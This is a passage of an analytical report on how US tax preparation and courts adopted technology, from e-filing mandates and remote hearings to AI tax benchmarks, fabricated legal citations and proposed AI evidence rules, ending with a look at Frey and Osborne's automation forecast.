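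In 2011 the IRS issued rules that would have required paid preparers, an expected 600,000 to 700,000 people, to pass an exam, pay annual fees and take at least 15 hours of courses a year. Three independent preparers sued, and in February 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The IRS had relied on an 1884 statute that lets it regulate people who represent others before the Treasury. Judge Kavanaugh (2014), in *Sabina Loving, et al v. IRS, et al*, wrote that a preparer helps a taxpayer but doesn't represent one. The preparer can't bind the client, who ordinarily still has to sign the return, and someone who is only filing has no dispute with the IRS. Congress had also passed specific penalties for preparers, which would have been unnecessary if the IRS had already held such broad powers.

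The ruling left the IRS with a voluntary training programme. Congress could still give the agency the power that *Loving* found it lacked, and ETAAC asked for this again in June 2026, more than 12 years after the decision. The committee's members include enrolled agents and other tax practitioners, who might gain from stricter rules for their uncredentialed competitors, but poor work by preparers is a real problem. Tax software has faced no federal licensing law like the Texas law that briefly stopped sales of Parsons's legal program.

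### Electronic filing since 1986

Preparers could use software without permission, but they couldn't send returns electronically until the IRS could receive them. The IRS (2011) describes a 1986 pilot in which five preparers filed 25,000 simple returns. For each transmission, an IRS employee had to plug a telephone into a modem. Many preparers suspected that the government wanted extra information for audits. Two large chains, H&R Block and Jackson Hewitt, agreed to try the system, and others followed. Electronic filing went nationwide in 1990.

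In 1998 Congress set a goal of 80% electronic filing by 2007. The electronic filing shares below come from ETAAC (2001) for 1997 to 2000 and from Infoplease's *Number of Individual Income Tax Returns Filed Electronically* (2020) for 2001 to 2010. The later figures come from the Government Accountability Office's *E-Filing Tax Returns* (2011), the Journal of Accountancy, the IRS's *Calendar Year Projections of Individual Returns by Major Processing Categories* (2025), and CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Provides Year in Review in 2025 Data Book*.

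| Year | Individual returns e-filed | Year | Individual returns e-filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 16% | 2006 | 54% |
| 1998 | 20% | 2007 | 57% |
| 1999 | 23% | 2008 | 58% |
| 2000 | 28% | 2009 | 67% |
| 2001 | 31% | 2010 | 70% |
| 2002 | 36% | 2011 | About 79% (to August) |
| 2003 | 40% | 2015 | 86% (projected) |
| 2004 | 47% | 2024 | 94% |
| 2005 | 51% | Fiscal 2025 | 94% |

Electronic filing took 19 years to pass 50% of individual federal tax returns in the US, even though it was quicker for almost everyone. E-filers could expect a refund within three weeks, while paper filers waited six to eight. In 1998 Congress set a goal of 80% by 2007, which required a rise of nearly seven percentage points a year, but the actual rise was about four.

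The electronic share jumped in 2009 partly because stimulus payments had held it down the year before. In 2008, millions of people who don't normally file sent in a return to claim a payment, which raised the total number of returns. The number of e-filed returns grew more in 2008 (by 9.9 million) than in 2009 (by 5.1 million).

### What the mandate changed

In 2009 Congress required preparers who expected to file more than ten returns a year to file them electronically. The IRS applied the rule in 2011 to those with 100 or more returns, and to the rest in 2012. It first expected the mandate to raise the share of returns filed electronically in 2011 to 82%. It cut that forecast to 75% after concluding that clients could still choose to mail in their returns themselves, as GAO's *Electronic Tax Return Filing* explains. The actual share was between the two forecasts.

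GAO also gives separate rates for returns by paid preparers and returns that taxpayers prepared themselves, which the mandate did not cover.

| Year | Paid preparers' returns e-filed | Self-prepared returns e-filed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 65.3% | 41.7% |
| 2007 | 69.0% | 44.7% |
| 2008 | 71.7% | 44.3% |
| 2009 | 75.4% | 58.9% |
| 2010 | 77.9% | 64.1% |
| 2011 (to July 2) | 89.2% | 71.5% |

The preparers' e-filing rate rose by 11.4 points in 2011, after rising about three points a year, which suggests the mandate added roughly eight points. But the self-prepared rate rose by 7.4 points with no mandate, and if the same causes would have raised the preparers' rate just as much, the mandate added only four. Neither estimate is very good, partly because the IRS had stopped mailing out paper forms, which probably affected people who did their own returns more than it affected professionals.

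Preparers adapted quickly to the e-filing mandate, although the IRS had no power under the tax code to fine those who ignored it. It helped that they hardly had to change how they worked. In 2010 people already prepared 91% of all returns with software, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) had found that even preparers who filed on paper mostly used it, then printed and mailed the returns. Among the 26 preparers GAO interviewed, the five newcomers to e-filing complained of extra fees and paperwork, but one said that the process went more smoothly after about ten returns. Preparers might adopt AI as quickly under a mandate if it were already part of their software, but there is little reason to expect the same speed if the mandate required a new way of working.

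### Paid and self-prepared returns

Professionals had e-filed 73.9 million returns by April 24, 2026, and individuals had e-filed 65.3 million, according to the IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026). The professionals' share depends heavily on the date of the count, so the table also includes an earlier IRS count from February and the October counts in the IRS's *2025 Filing season statistics* (2025).

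| Returns e-filed by | Professionals | Self-prepared | Professionals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20, 2026 | 17.8 million | 23.6 million | 43.0% |
| April 25, 2025 | 73.5 million | 64.1 million | 53.4% |
| April 24, 2026 | 73.9 million | 65.3 million | 53.1% |
| October 18, 2024 | 84.8 million | 66.0 million | 56.2% |
| October 17, 2025 | 86.8 million | 66.8 million | 56.5% |

Professionals' share of electronically filed tax returns fell by 0.3 percentage points, or about 450,000 returns, from April 2025 to April 2026. Comparing April 2026 with October 2025 would instead show a drop of more than three points, which could be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT. That larger drop is mostly seasonal. People with simple returns and a refund due tend to file early, often by themselves, while those who request extensions often have complicated affairs and an accountant. Professionals filed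 83% of the new electronic returns between late April and mid-October 2025.

Older e-filing data can mislead in a similar way, because most people who did their own taxes still filed on paper. In 1997 professionals sent 14.4 million electronic returns, and people filing online from home sent 0.4 million. Counting both paper and electronic returns, TIGTA reported that nearly 60% of individual taxpayers paid a preparer in 2013. In 2024 the share was between 53% and 59%, depending on how many of the 10.3 million paper returns came from preparers. The share therefore fell by at most about seven percentage points in 11 years, and may have barely changed.

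The IRS expects preparers' share of e-filed returns to change little, from 57% in 2024 to 56% in 2028, when it projects they will e-file 87.4 million returns. If anything, its forecast of their volume looks low, since they had nearly reached that number by October 2025.

### Why people kept paying

Tax law keeps changing, and software can't remove all of the difficulty. For the 2026 season, taxpayers had new deductions for tips, overtime and car loan interest, and another for older people. Accounting Today's *Tax Strategy* reports that about 25 million returns claimed the overtime deduction, far more than forecast, and that some people may have entered overtime that didn't qualify. Employers did not have to report the qualifying amount that year. A program can subtract the deduction correctly and still give the wrong answer if the user doesn't know which overtime counts. The IRS issued its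 final rules on tips on April 10, five days before the filing deadline.

People also hire tax professionals because they fear making a mistake, but professionals often make mistakes too. In 2006, GAO staff posed as customers at 19 branches of tax preparation chains. Only two preparers calculated the correct tax and refund, and all 19 made some kind of mistake, according to *The Kindler and Gentler IRS Is Targeting E File* (2012). The sample is tiny and 20 years old, but it is evidence against assuming that paid preparers get returns right.

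Some customers use the big chains to get cash sooner. The chains have long offered loans or advances against a refund, and let customers pay the preparation fee out of the refund. The average refund was $3,268 by late April 2026, so a family behind on its rent may care more about getting some of that money today than about which software is best.

Software also made preparers faster. Suppose a preparer charges $100 an hour and a return takes two hours by hand, while a home program costs $60. Hiring the preparer costs $140 more than using the program. If the preparer buys similar software and finishes in an hour, the difference falls to $40, and many people would pay that to avoid doing their own return. AI could narrow the gap further if preparers pass on the savings. It could also make home software easier to use, so it could either raise or lower the share of returns done by paid preparers.

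### Free File and Direct File

Tax software companies needed no licence, but for years they had an agreement that kept the government from competing with them. In 2002 the IRS promised not to offer its own free online filing service. In return, a group of companies agreed to provide free software to taxpayers below an income limit, through a programme called Free File that opened in 2003.

Only about 2.5 million taxpayers filed through Free File in the 2019 season, or 2.4% of the 104 million who were eligible, according to the Treasury's inspector general. More than 14 million others who qualified may have paid for software. That year ProPublica reported that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and H&R Block had hidden their Free File pages from search engines. The IRS dropped its promise not to compete with tax software companies at the end of 2019, and both companies later left the programme.

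The industry had lobbied against a government filing service for years. It argued that the service would duplicate existing products at public expense, and that an agency that collects taxes has a conflict of interest in helping people calculate them. Supporters answered that nobody should have to pay a company to meet a legal duty.

In 2024 the IRS opened Direct File, its own free filing service, in 12 states. About 141,000 people filed through it that year, and about 297,000 did in 2025, when it covered 25 states. Users rated it highly, but the Trump administration closed it for the 2026 season after opposition from the industry and many Republicans in Congress. A forecaster who extended the growth from 2024 to 2025 would have missed the political risk. But the closure had little effect on the national figures, because Direct File accounted for only about 0.4% of self-prepared electronic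 returns in 2025.

AI companies need the IRS's approval to file returns electronically. People who work out their taxes with a general chatbot must still enter the numbers into approved software or print and mail the forms.

### Jobs in tax and accounting

Employment of accountants and auditors grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These workers also audit, keep books and advise businesses, so the growth is weak evidence about tax preparation. The Bureau has a separate category for tax preparers, and a well-known 2013 forecast put that occupation's probability of automation at 0.99. The Bureau's employer survey counts fewer than 100,000 tax preparers, compared with the 600,000 or more people the IRS had hoped to regulate.

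The survey excludes the self-employed and puts accountants who prepare returns in another category. It also collects staffing data from employers in May and November, when many seasonal preparers are not working, so a chain could replace half of its February staff with AI and barely change the official figure. The number of returns that professionals file is a better guide to demand for their services, but it doesn't show whether each return takes less labour.

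### AI returns in 2025 and 2026

By October 2026, preparers could buy software that drafts a return before they look at it. The Professions Cloud's *AI Now Prepares the Return* (2026) compares products from Wolters Kluwer, Thomson Reuters and Black Ore. These are assistive because a person reviews the return. *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes* (Cutajar, 2026), a trade magazine article, warns that taxpayers who use AI at home often have no such check. IRS filing counts don't measure how common either practice is. For example, if someone does their taxes with a chatbot and files through TurboTax, the IRS records an ordinary self-prepared return.

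AI's performance on tests of tax return preparation has improved a great deal, but the best models still make too many errors to file returns without a check. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) found that the best models calculated fewer than a third of federal returns correctly, even though the cases were simplified and the models had all the necessary information. The models misused tax tables and got eligibility wrong. The researchers worked at Column Tax, a company that sells tax software.

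*TaxLab*, a newer benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, is more realistic. It has 55 invented taxpayers for the 2025 tax year, and the model must notice when a fact is missing and ask for it. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result right in 81.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the stricter test of getting every checked entry right, with 64.0%. With only 55 cases, that score could easily be off by a dozen points, and it can't be compared directly with the 2025 result because the tasks differ. The strongest models made most of their errors in a few areas, such as medical deductions, so a preparer could concentrate on checking those.

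These scores compare well with the preparers' two correct returns out of 19 in 2006, but the models worked on different cases. The most useful missing test would compare AI, uncredentialed preparers and accountants on the same new cases.

Corporate tax work is harder for AI models. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests how well models research the kinds of questions a company's tax department handles. Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 77.6% with partial credit, but only 49.2% of its answers met every requirement. It did best on calculations and worst on disputes and precedents.

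Consumer chatbots are particularly weak on new laws. The Finance Buff gave four of them a tax calculation and concluded that three would have got it right at the first attempt if not for a new deduction for charitable gifts. Two corrected themselves when asked to check again. The test used only one question, and users who don't suspect an error may not ask for a check. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reports that incorrect answers from the agency's own chatbots could also lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns.

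### Who pays for an AI's mistake

Taxpayers owe the correct amount of tax no matter who or what prepared the return. If a chatbot's advice leads someone in the 22% tax bracket to deduct $5,000 of overtime pay that doesn't qualify, that person owes another $1,100 plus interest, and the usual penalty for carelessness is 20% of the shortfall, or $220. Courts sometimes waive the penalty for people who gave a competent adviser all the facts and followed the advice. They have generally been less forgiving of people who blamed their software. Hiring a professional can therefore provide some protection against penalties as well as help with the forms.

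A paid preparer can face separate penalties for taking an unreasonable position on a return (TIGTA, *Improvements Are Needed In Assessing And Enforcing Internal Revenue Code Section 6694*, 2013). Using AI to draft the return doesn't remove that responsibility. It is less clear whether the penalties would apply to a company whose AI completed returns for the public with no human preparer. Such a company might count as a preparer, since Treasury rules define one as someone who prepares all or a substantial part of a return for pay.

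Intuit and H&R Block already promise to pay penalties and interest caused by calculation errors in their software. That promise is less useful when the hard part is deciding whether a deduction applies. An AI company that also covered wrong advice would give taxpayers a much stronger reason to do without a preparer. To set a price for that coverage, the company would first need to know its error rate on next year's tax law.

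## Courts

Courts write much of their own procedure, so they can often order lawyers to file electronically, whereas Congress had to pass a law in 2009 to make tax preparers do so. Courts can also gain directly from the change, because they use the technology themselves and their staff have less to type when lawyers file electronically. Past changes in the courts help test the common claim that, in slow institutions, a mandate or an emergency speeds adoption more than better technology does.

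### Electronic filing

The first electronic filing in a federal pilot arrived in Cleveland on January 3, 1996, in a maritime asbestos case (Apple, 1996, *Electronic Filing Comes to State and Federal Courts*). The court had good reason to volunteer because it received tens of thousands of new asbestos cases a year, each with about 100 parties (Greenwood and Bockweg, 2012, *Insights to Building a Successful E-Filing Case Management Service*). The *Electronic Case Filing (ECF)* page of the US District Court, Northern District of Ohio, lists an order that made electronic filing compulsory in those cases.

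The system reached other federal courts in stages. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Case Management/Electronic Case Files* (2005), a memo to the Chief Justice, reports 14 pilot courts by 2000, when the national rollout began. By November 2005, 91 bankruptcy courts and 84 of the 94 district courts had the system. By 2012, every federal court except the Supreme Court used it.

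Lawyers can ignore a system that a court has installed, so adoption also depends on whether they use it. In August 2005, they opened 82% of new bankruptcy cases electronically (125,000 of 152,000). By 2012, according to Greenwood and Bockweg, all the courts either required or strongly preferred electronic filing for documents after the first one in a case.

The mandates only partly explain why lawyers adopted electronic filing. It also saved them the cost of copying and delivering documents, and lines of law firm couriers disappeared from clerks' offices, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The early rules were lenient, to ease lawyers' worries about the new system. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), courts badly needed the case management software that came with electronic filing, but at first they could decline the electronic filing part. Most of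 this history comes from people who built or ran the system, and they had little reason to dwell on complaints.

State courts started at about the same time as the federal courts but progressed much less evenly. In 2012 Greenwood and Bockweg still described many state systems as limited and poorly connected to the courts' case records. The federal courts had one office to write the software and help each court install it, while county courts in many states had separate budgets, clerks and suppliers.

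In Texas, a central order extended electronic filing to counties that had not adopted it voluntarily. The state's courts had offered voluntary electronic filing since 2003, but many counties had not joined. In December 2012 the Texas Supreme Court ordered lawyers to file civil cases electronically, starting with the largest counties in January 2014 and reaching the smallest in July 2016.

### Remote hearings

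Some courts had used video for prisoners' first appearances for decades before 2020. But Texas courts had never held a civil hearing by video before the pandemic, according to a 2021 report by the Pew Charitable Trusts. From March 2020 to February 2021, they held 1.1 million remote hearings, civil and criminal. Michigan's courts held more than 35,000 video hearings in April and May 2020, compared with none in the same months of 2019.

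The alternative to video hearings got much worse between February and April 2020, while video calls themselves hardly improved. A judge who refused to hold a hearing by video in February would hold it in person, but in April the same judge might have to postpone it indefinitely.

Once courthouses reopened, courts kept some remote hearings and dropped others. Federal criminal procedure normally requires defendants to attend in person. Congress relaxed that rule in March 2020 for many hearings if the defendant agreed, but the exception expired in May 2023. Civil courts kept more of their remote hearings. Texas adopted a permanent rule on remote appearances in 2023, and California's Judicial Council reported about 150,000 remote civil hearings a month after the emergency.

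The advantages and drawbacks of video help explain which hearings stayed online. A lawyer who would otherwise drive two hours to a ten-minute scheduling hearing gains a lot from video, but the judge may gain nothing. The National Center for State Courts found that remote hearings in Texas took about a third longer than hearings in person, so a judge who could hear 12 cases a day in person would hear about nine remotely. Remote testimony at trial is more controversial because jurors need to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. It was still among the disputed federal proposals in early 2026, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

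### Stenographers and recordings

Court reporters, or stenographers, type a word-for-word record of hearings on a special machine. Their work scores very high on exposure to AI, but courts had an alternative, audio recording, long before AI could do the work. Alaska's courts have relied on audio recordings since statehood in 1959. The Federal Judicial Center compared tape recorders with stenographers in federal courtrooms and concluded in 1983 that recording was cheaper and produced transcripts at least as accurate.

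Four decades later, many American courts still depended on stenographers, partly because state laws protected their role. In 2024 California allowed electronic recording in minor criminal cases and smaller civil ones but prohibited it in family, probate and larger civil cases, though the state didn't have enough court reporters to cover them. The Los Angeles trial court counted more than 525,000 hearings without a word-for-word record from January 2023 to June 2024. In September 2024 its presiding judge issued an order allowing recordings in some of these cases when basic rights were at stake and no reporter was available.

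The shortage of reporters was a kind of emergency, but it didn't cause anything like the 2020 rush to video. A closed courthouse affects everyone with a case, while a missing transcript mainly hurts people who later want to appeal, many of whom can't afford a private reporter. Stenographers also had an organised profession to defend the statute, whereas couriers had no comparable power to keep lawyers filing on paper.

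Doubts about the accuracy of speech recognition were also reasonable. A 2020 study led by Allison Koenecke found that five companies' systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In a 2019 experiment in Philadelphia, court stenographers correctly transcribed only about 83% of the words in recordings of African American English, although certification required 95% accuracy. The software has improved since then, so a court should compare current products with its own reporters before relying on either study.

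In 2022, California began licensing voice writers, who repeat everything said in court into a mask while speech recognition software turns their words into text. This allowed the state to accept the technology while keeping a licensed person in the courtroom to certify the transcript.

### Online dispute resolution

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal handles disputes online from application to decision. It opened in 2016 for disputes in shared-ownership buildings such as condominiums, then added small claims of up to C$5,000 in 2017 and some vehicle injury cases in 2019. A free online questionnaire explains the user's options and helps start a claim. The parties can then negotiate, get help from a case manager or ask for a binding decision from a human tribunal member. The tribunal receives several thousand disputes a year.

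The province first planned a voluntary tribunal but made it compulsory for most of these disputes before it opened. Making it compulsory may have mattered more than the software. In 2016 the European Union also opened an online platform for disputes between consumers and traders, but traders could refuse to take part. The European Commission estimated that the platform led to only about 200 cases a year across the union, and closed it in July 2025.

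The European platform also differed from the other service in that it passed complaints to separate dispute bodies and handled only online purchases. Still, a defendant who doesn't want to pay has little reason to join a voluntary process, however convenient the website is.

The tribunal's caseload shows that a government can move a whole class of small disputes online when it also controls where people must bring them. People make the tribunal's decisions, so the caseload doesn't measure how much of the judging software can do.

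### Pretrial risk scores

A pretrial risk score estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. The score is based on information such as the defendant's age and criminal record. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider such a score and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason.

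Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations tied to the scores, 90% of defendants would have qualified for immediate release without paying money, but only 29% received it. Judges therefore overruled the recommendation for at least 61 of every 90 defendants who qualified, or 68%. The law increased releases slightly, but the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

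A randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which gave judges the score in some cases and withheld it in others, also found little effect on their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider literature and found large gaps in research on how judges respond to these scores. An accurate score does not guarantee good decisions, because a judge may ignore it or follow it only for some defendants.

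Judges have reason to be cautious because the public may blame them if a released defendant commits a serious crime, but nobody can know whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. Defendants have objections too. One interviewee told Yu and colleagues that a defence lawyer could once cross-examine the expert who assessed a client's risk, but can't cross-examine a risk score. Both concerns remain when a legislature makes the score compulsory.

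### What mandates can speed up

The effect of an order depended on whether people could avoid changing what they did.

| Change | Could people carry on as before? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory electronic filing | No, the clerk could refuse paper | Nearly all lawyers filed electronically |
| Remote hearings in 2020 | No, courthouses were closed | More than a million hearings in Texas in a year |
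| British Columbia's online tribunal | No, most claimants had to start there | Several thousand disputes a year |
| Kentucky's risk scores | Yes, judges could still set bail | Judges overruled most recommendations for release |

This supports the claim that orders and emergencies speed up adoption, but it also overstates their effect. Courts tend to require technologies that already work, so a comparison of successful mandates leaves out products that were too poor for anyone to require. The effect of an emergency also depends on what technology is available. A pandemic in 1985 would have closed courthouses just as quickly, but courts couldn't have moved a million hearings onto home computers.

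Better technology makes adoption possible, and a mandate often explains why everyone adopts it at once. In 1983, good evidence supported court recording, but no general order required it, and stenographers kept much of their work. A forecaster who sees a capable product should ask who could require its use and whether that person would gain from doing so.

### Invented citations

Generative AI has spread among lawyers without courts requiring it, and judges first had to deal with its mistakes. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports that courts have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving fabricated material, mostly from people representing themselves.

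That count comes from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About 60% date from 2026, but the number fell during the year:

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| October 1 to November 23 | 117 |

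Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI. At the same pace, the last quarter would end with about 200 cases, though the final number will probably be higher because some decisions reach the database late. Cases fell 19% from the first quarter to the third, while AI use was probably growing, so the risk per filing may have fallen faster.

The database counts only errors that somebody noticed and a court mentioned. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate tracker in Britain had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. Charlotin doesn't think the worldwide total is large, and the US federal courts alone were receiving more than 60 million docket entries and documents a year by 2012. But a misrepresented real case is harder to spot than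 an invented one, so a drop in fake cases wouldn't prove that legal research has become reliable.

The mistakes also go beyond citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony. Fines give lawyers a strong reason to check their filings, since a sanction can also damage their reputation or lead to professional discipline. Fines work less well on people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose and may not know how to look up a case.

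### Disclosure orders and judges' own mistakes

Some judges responded with standing orders, which apply to every case a judge hears. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Other judges issued orders with different wording. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate for all its cases but dropped the idea in 2024 after lawyers objected.

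Other courts rely on the existing duty to check a filing. The law firm Baker Botts reported in June 2026 that the federal court for eastern Virginia had no standing orders on AI but expected lawyers to verify their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that one state went further that year, amending its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

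A duty to verify AI output looks more durable than a duty to disclose AI use. Word processors and legal databases increasingly include AI, so a disclosure could soon appear on nearly every filing and be of little use to the judge. Knowing which product a lawyer used doesn't establish that the filing is accurate either. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools, although newer versions may do better.

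In July 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT for one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other. Neither draft had gone through the judge's usual checks. A lawyer who cites a fake case can be fined, but a judge can replace the order, so the people affected depend on someone noticing the error.

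That same month, the federal judiciary issued interim guidance that permits judges and their staff to use AI but warns against delegating decisions to it. The guidance tells users to check AI output and consider when to disclose AI use, and leaves individual courts to write their own policies. New York's state courts have an interim AI policy and a court rule on AI, both cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026). Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* lists AI misuse among the main topics at a meeting of federal judicial leaders in September 2026.

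### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Courts also have to decide when a jury may see an AI system's conclusions. Suppose a police officer runs a blurry photograph through face recognition software, which identifies the defendant. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness who relied on the software would have to show that its methods were reliable. It is less clear whether an officer who only ran the software would have to do the same.

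Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding AI evidence offered without an expert witness to the standards for expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the federal advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for public comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

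According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), some commenters saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that unexamined AI evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters also disagreed on whether a party should always need an expert to explain the system.

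In May 2026 the committee revised the rule but decided not to publish the revision. It would cover only artificial intelligence and require reasonable notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. The exception would let developers use good performance data, an option many licensing rules don't offer.

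Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect. Federal rule changes normally take effect on December 1, so the earliest realistic date is December 2029. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract saying the proposal did not survive public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials were moving towards shelving the project in the autumn. A forecast should therefore allow a substantial chance that the rule never takes effect.

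Ontario was moving faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's rules committee expected to have draft text in November 2026 on both AI evidence and deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or videos.

The American committee has drafted a deepfake rule but is holding it in reserve. Under the rule, a party who claims that a video is fake would first need some evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic, a stricter test than usual. The committee saw no urgency because only 15 judges in a federal survey had dealt with the issue. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reports that the survey covered nearly 1,000 judges, so the 15 were about 1.5% of them.

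Federal judicial leaders gave deepfakes more weight when Congress considered allowing cameras in federal courtrooms. They cited the risk in opposing the change in June 2026, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*. Both positions can be sensible, since courtroom footage would give forgers new material. But a forecaster shouldn't assume that courts worried about a technology will adopt every relevant rule at the same speed.

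### How judges use AI

Judges' use of AI is a partial counterexample to the claim about mandates. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of a random sample of federal judges. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, three years after ChatGPT appeared and without any order to do so. By comparison, federal electronic filing had reached only 14 courts about four years after its first pilot.

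Most AI use by federal judges was occasional. Northwestern's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that 22.4% of respondents used AI at least weekly and 30% had used it for legal research. Respondents were more likely to use legal AI products than general chatbots, according to the ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*.

The 60% figure is also uncertain because of the sample. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 112 of 502 judges replied. Chance alone gives a margin of error of about nine points either way. If none of the judges who did not reply had ever used AI, the true share would be only about 13%. That assumption is extreme, but judges interested in AI may well have been more willing to answer.

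Each judge can decide whether to allow AI in their chambers. About a third of federal judges surveyed permitted or encouraged it, 20% formally prohibited it and nearly 18% discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. A judge can use AI to summarise a long filing without approval from the lawyers in the case. Mandates played a much larger role in replacing paper filing, because everyone had to change together.

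Tests of legal reasoning are a weak guide to when a legislature would let software replace a judge. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model cases that human judges had already decided in experiments. The model followed precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions resembled those of law students in the same experiments. The paper leaves open whether this made it a better judge. Someone who values predictable rules might prefer the model, while someone who thinks judges should sometimes soften a harsh rule might not. Making models more accurate would not resolve that disagreement.

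### AI arbitrators

AI can be adopted more easily in arbitration than in court because the parties can agree on who decides their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. The AI analyses the claims and drafts a decision, but a human arbitrator reviews and signs it, so the service is assistive.

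AI would save the most, relative to the amount in dispute, on low-value claims. If an arbitrator charges $300 an hour and needs five hours for a $2,000 claim, the decision costs $1,500. If AI cut the human work to one hour, the decision would cost $300 plus the price of the software. Removing the human would save at most another $300 and could make the award harder to enforce, because the losing party might ask a court to set it aside by arguing that the law requires a human arbitrator.

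Some places, including California, are ruling out autonomous AI decisions before anyone has tested them. Governments have also moved more slowly than headlines suggested. In 2019 the press widely reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000, but its justice ministry later denied that the project existed. A better sign of progress would be a court enforcing an award that no human had reviewed, over the losing party's objection.

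## How past forecasts fared

A forecast that AI will take over a profession can fail at any of four steps: capability, permission from gatekeepers, use by professionals, and the effect on employment. To tell which step failed, an evaluator needs to know what the forecaster predicted and by when. Many well-known forecasts about the professions had no deadline, and critics often judge them by an outcome the forecaster didn't predict.

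### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

The most famous figure in this debate, that 47% of American jobs are at high risk from computers, comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). The two Oxford researchers produced it in three steps:

1. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they read the official task descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought current technology could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt surest about.
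2. For every occupation, they took nine ratings from the O\*NET database that measure things machines then found hard, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others.
3. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations. It learned how the labels varied with the nine ratings, then gave each of 702 occupations a probability between 0 and 1.

The classifier was trained on half of the labels and tested on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it gave the first the higher probability about 89% of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the test didn't compare them with any record of jobs that computers had taken over, so it can't show that they were right.

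| Occupation | Probability | Hand label |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | 0.99 | None |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 | 1 |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | 1 |
| Court reporters | 0.50 | None |
| Judicial law clerks | 0.41 | 1 |
| Judges and magistrates | 0.40 | 0 |
| Lawyers | 0.035 | 0 |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.0042 | 0 |

The classifier gave judges and their law clerks almost the same probability of automation, even though the researchers had labelled them differently. It gave waiters 0.94, although the researchers had labelled that job 0, meaning not automatable. None of the nine ratings it used measures whether the law reserves a job for licence holders. Lawyers scored low because their work seemed to need creative and social skills, and they would have scored the same if anyone could practise law.

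Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically feasible "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which puts the deadline anywhere from 2023 to 2033. They did not try to estimate how many jobs computers would actually replace, and they left out regulation and public resistance. But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace the high-probability occupations "relatively soon", which helps explain why many people read the paper as a forecast of job losses. Even in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel treats the 47% as a predicted fall in employment over 20 years.

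### Was 0.99 right for tax preparers?

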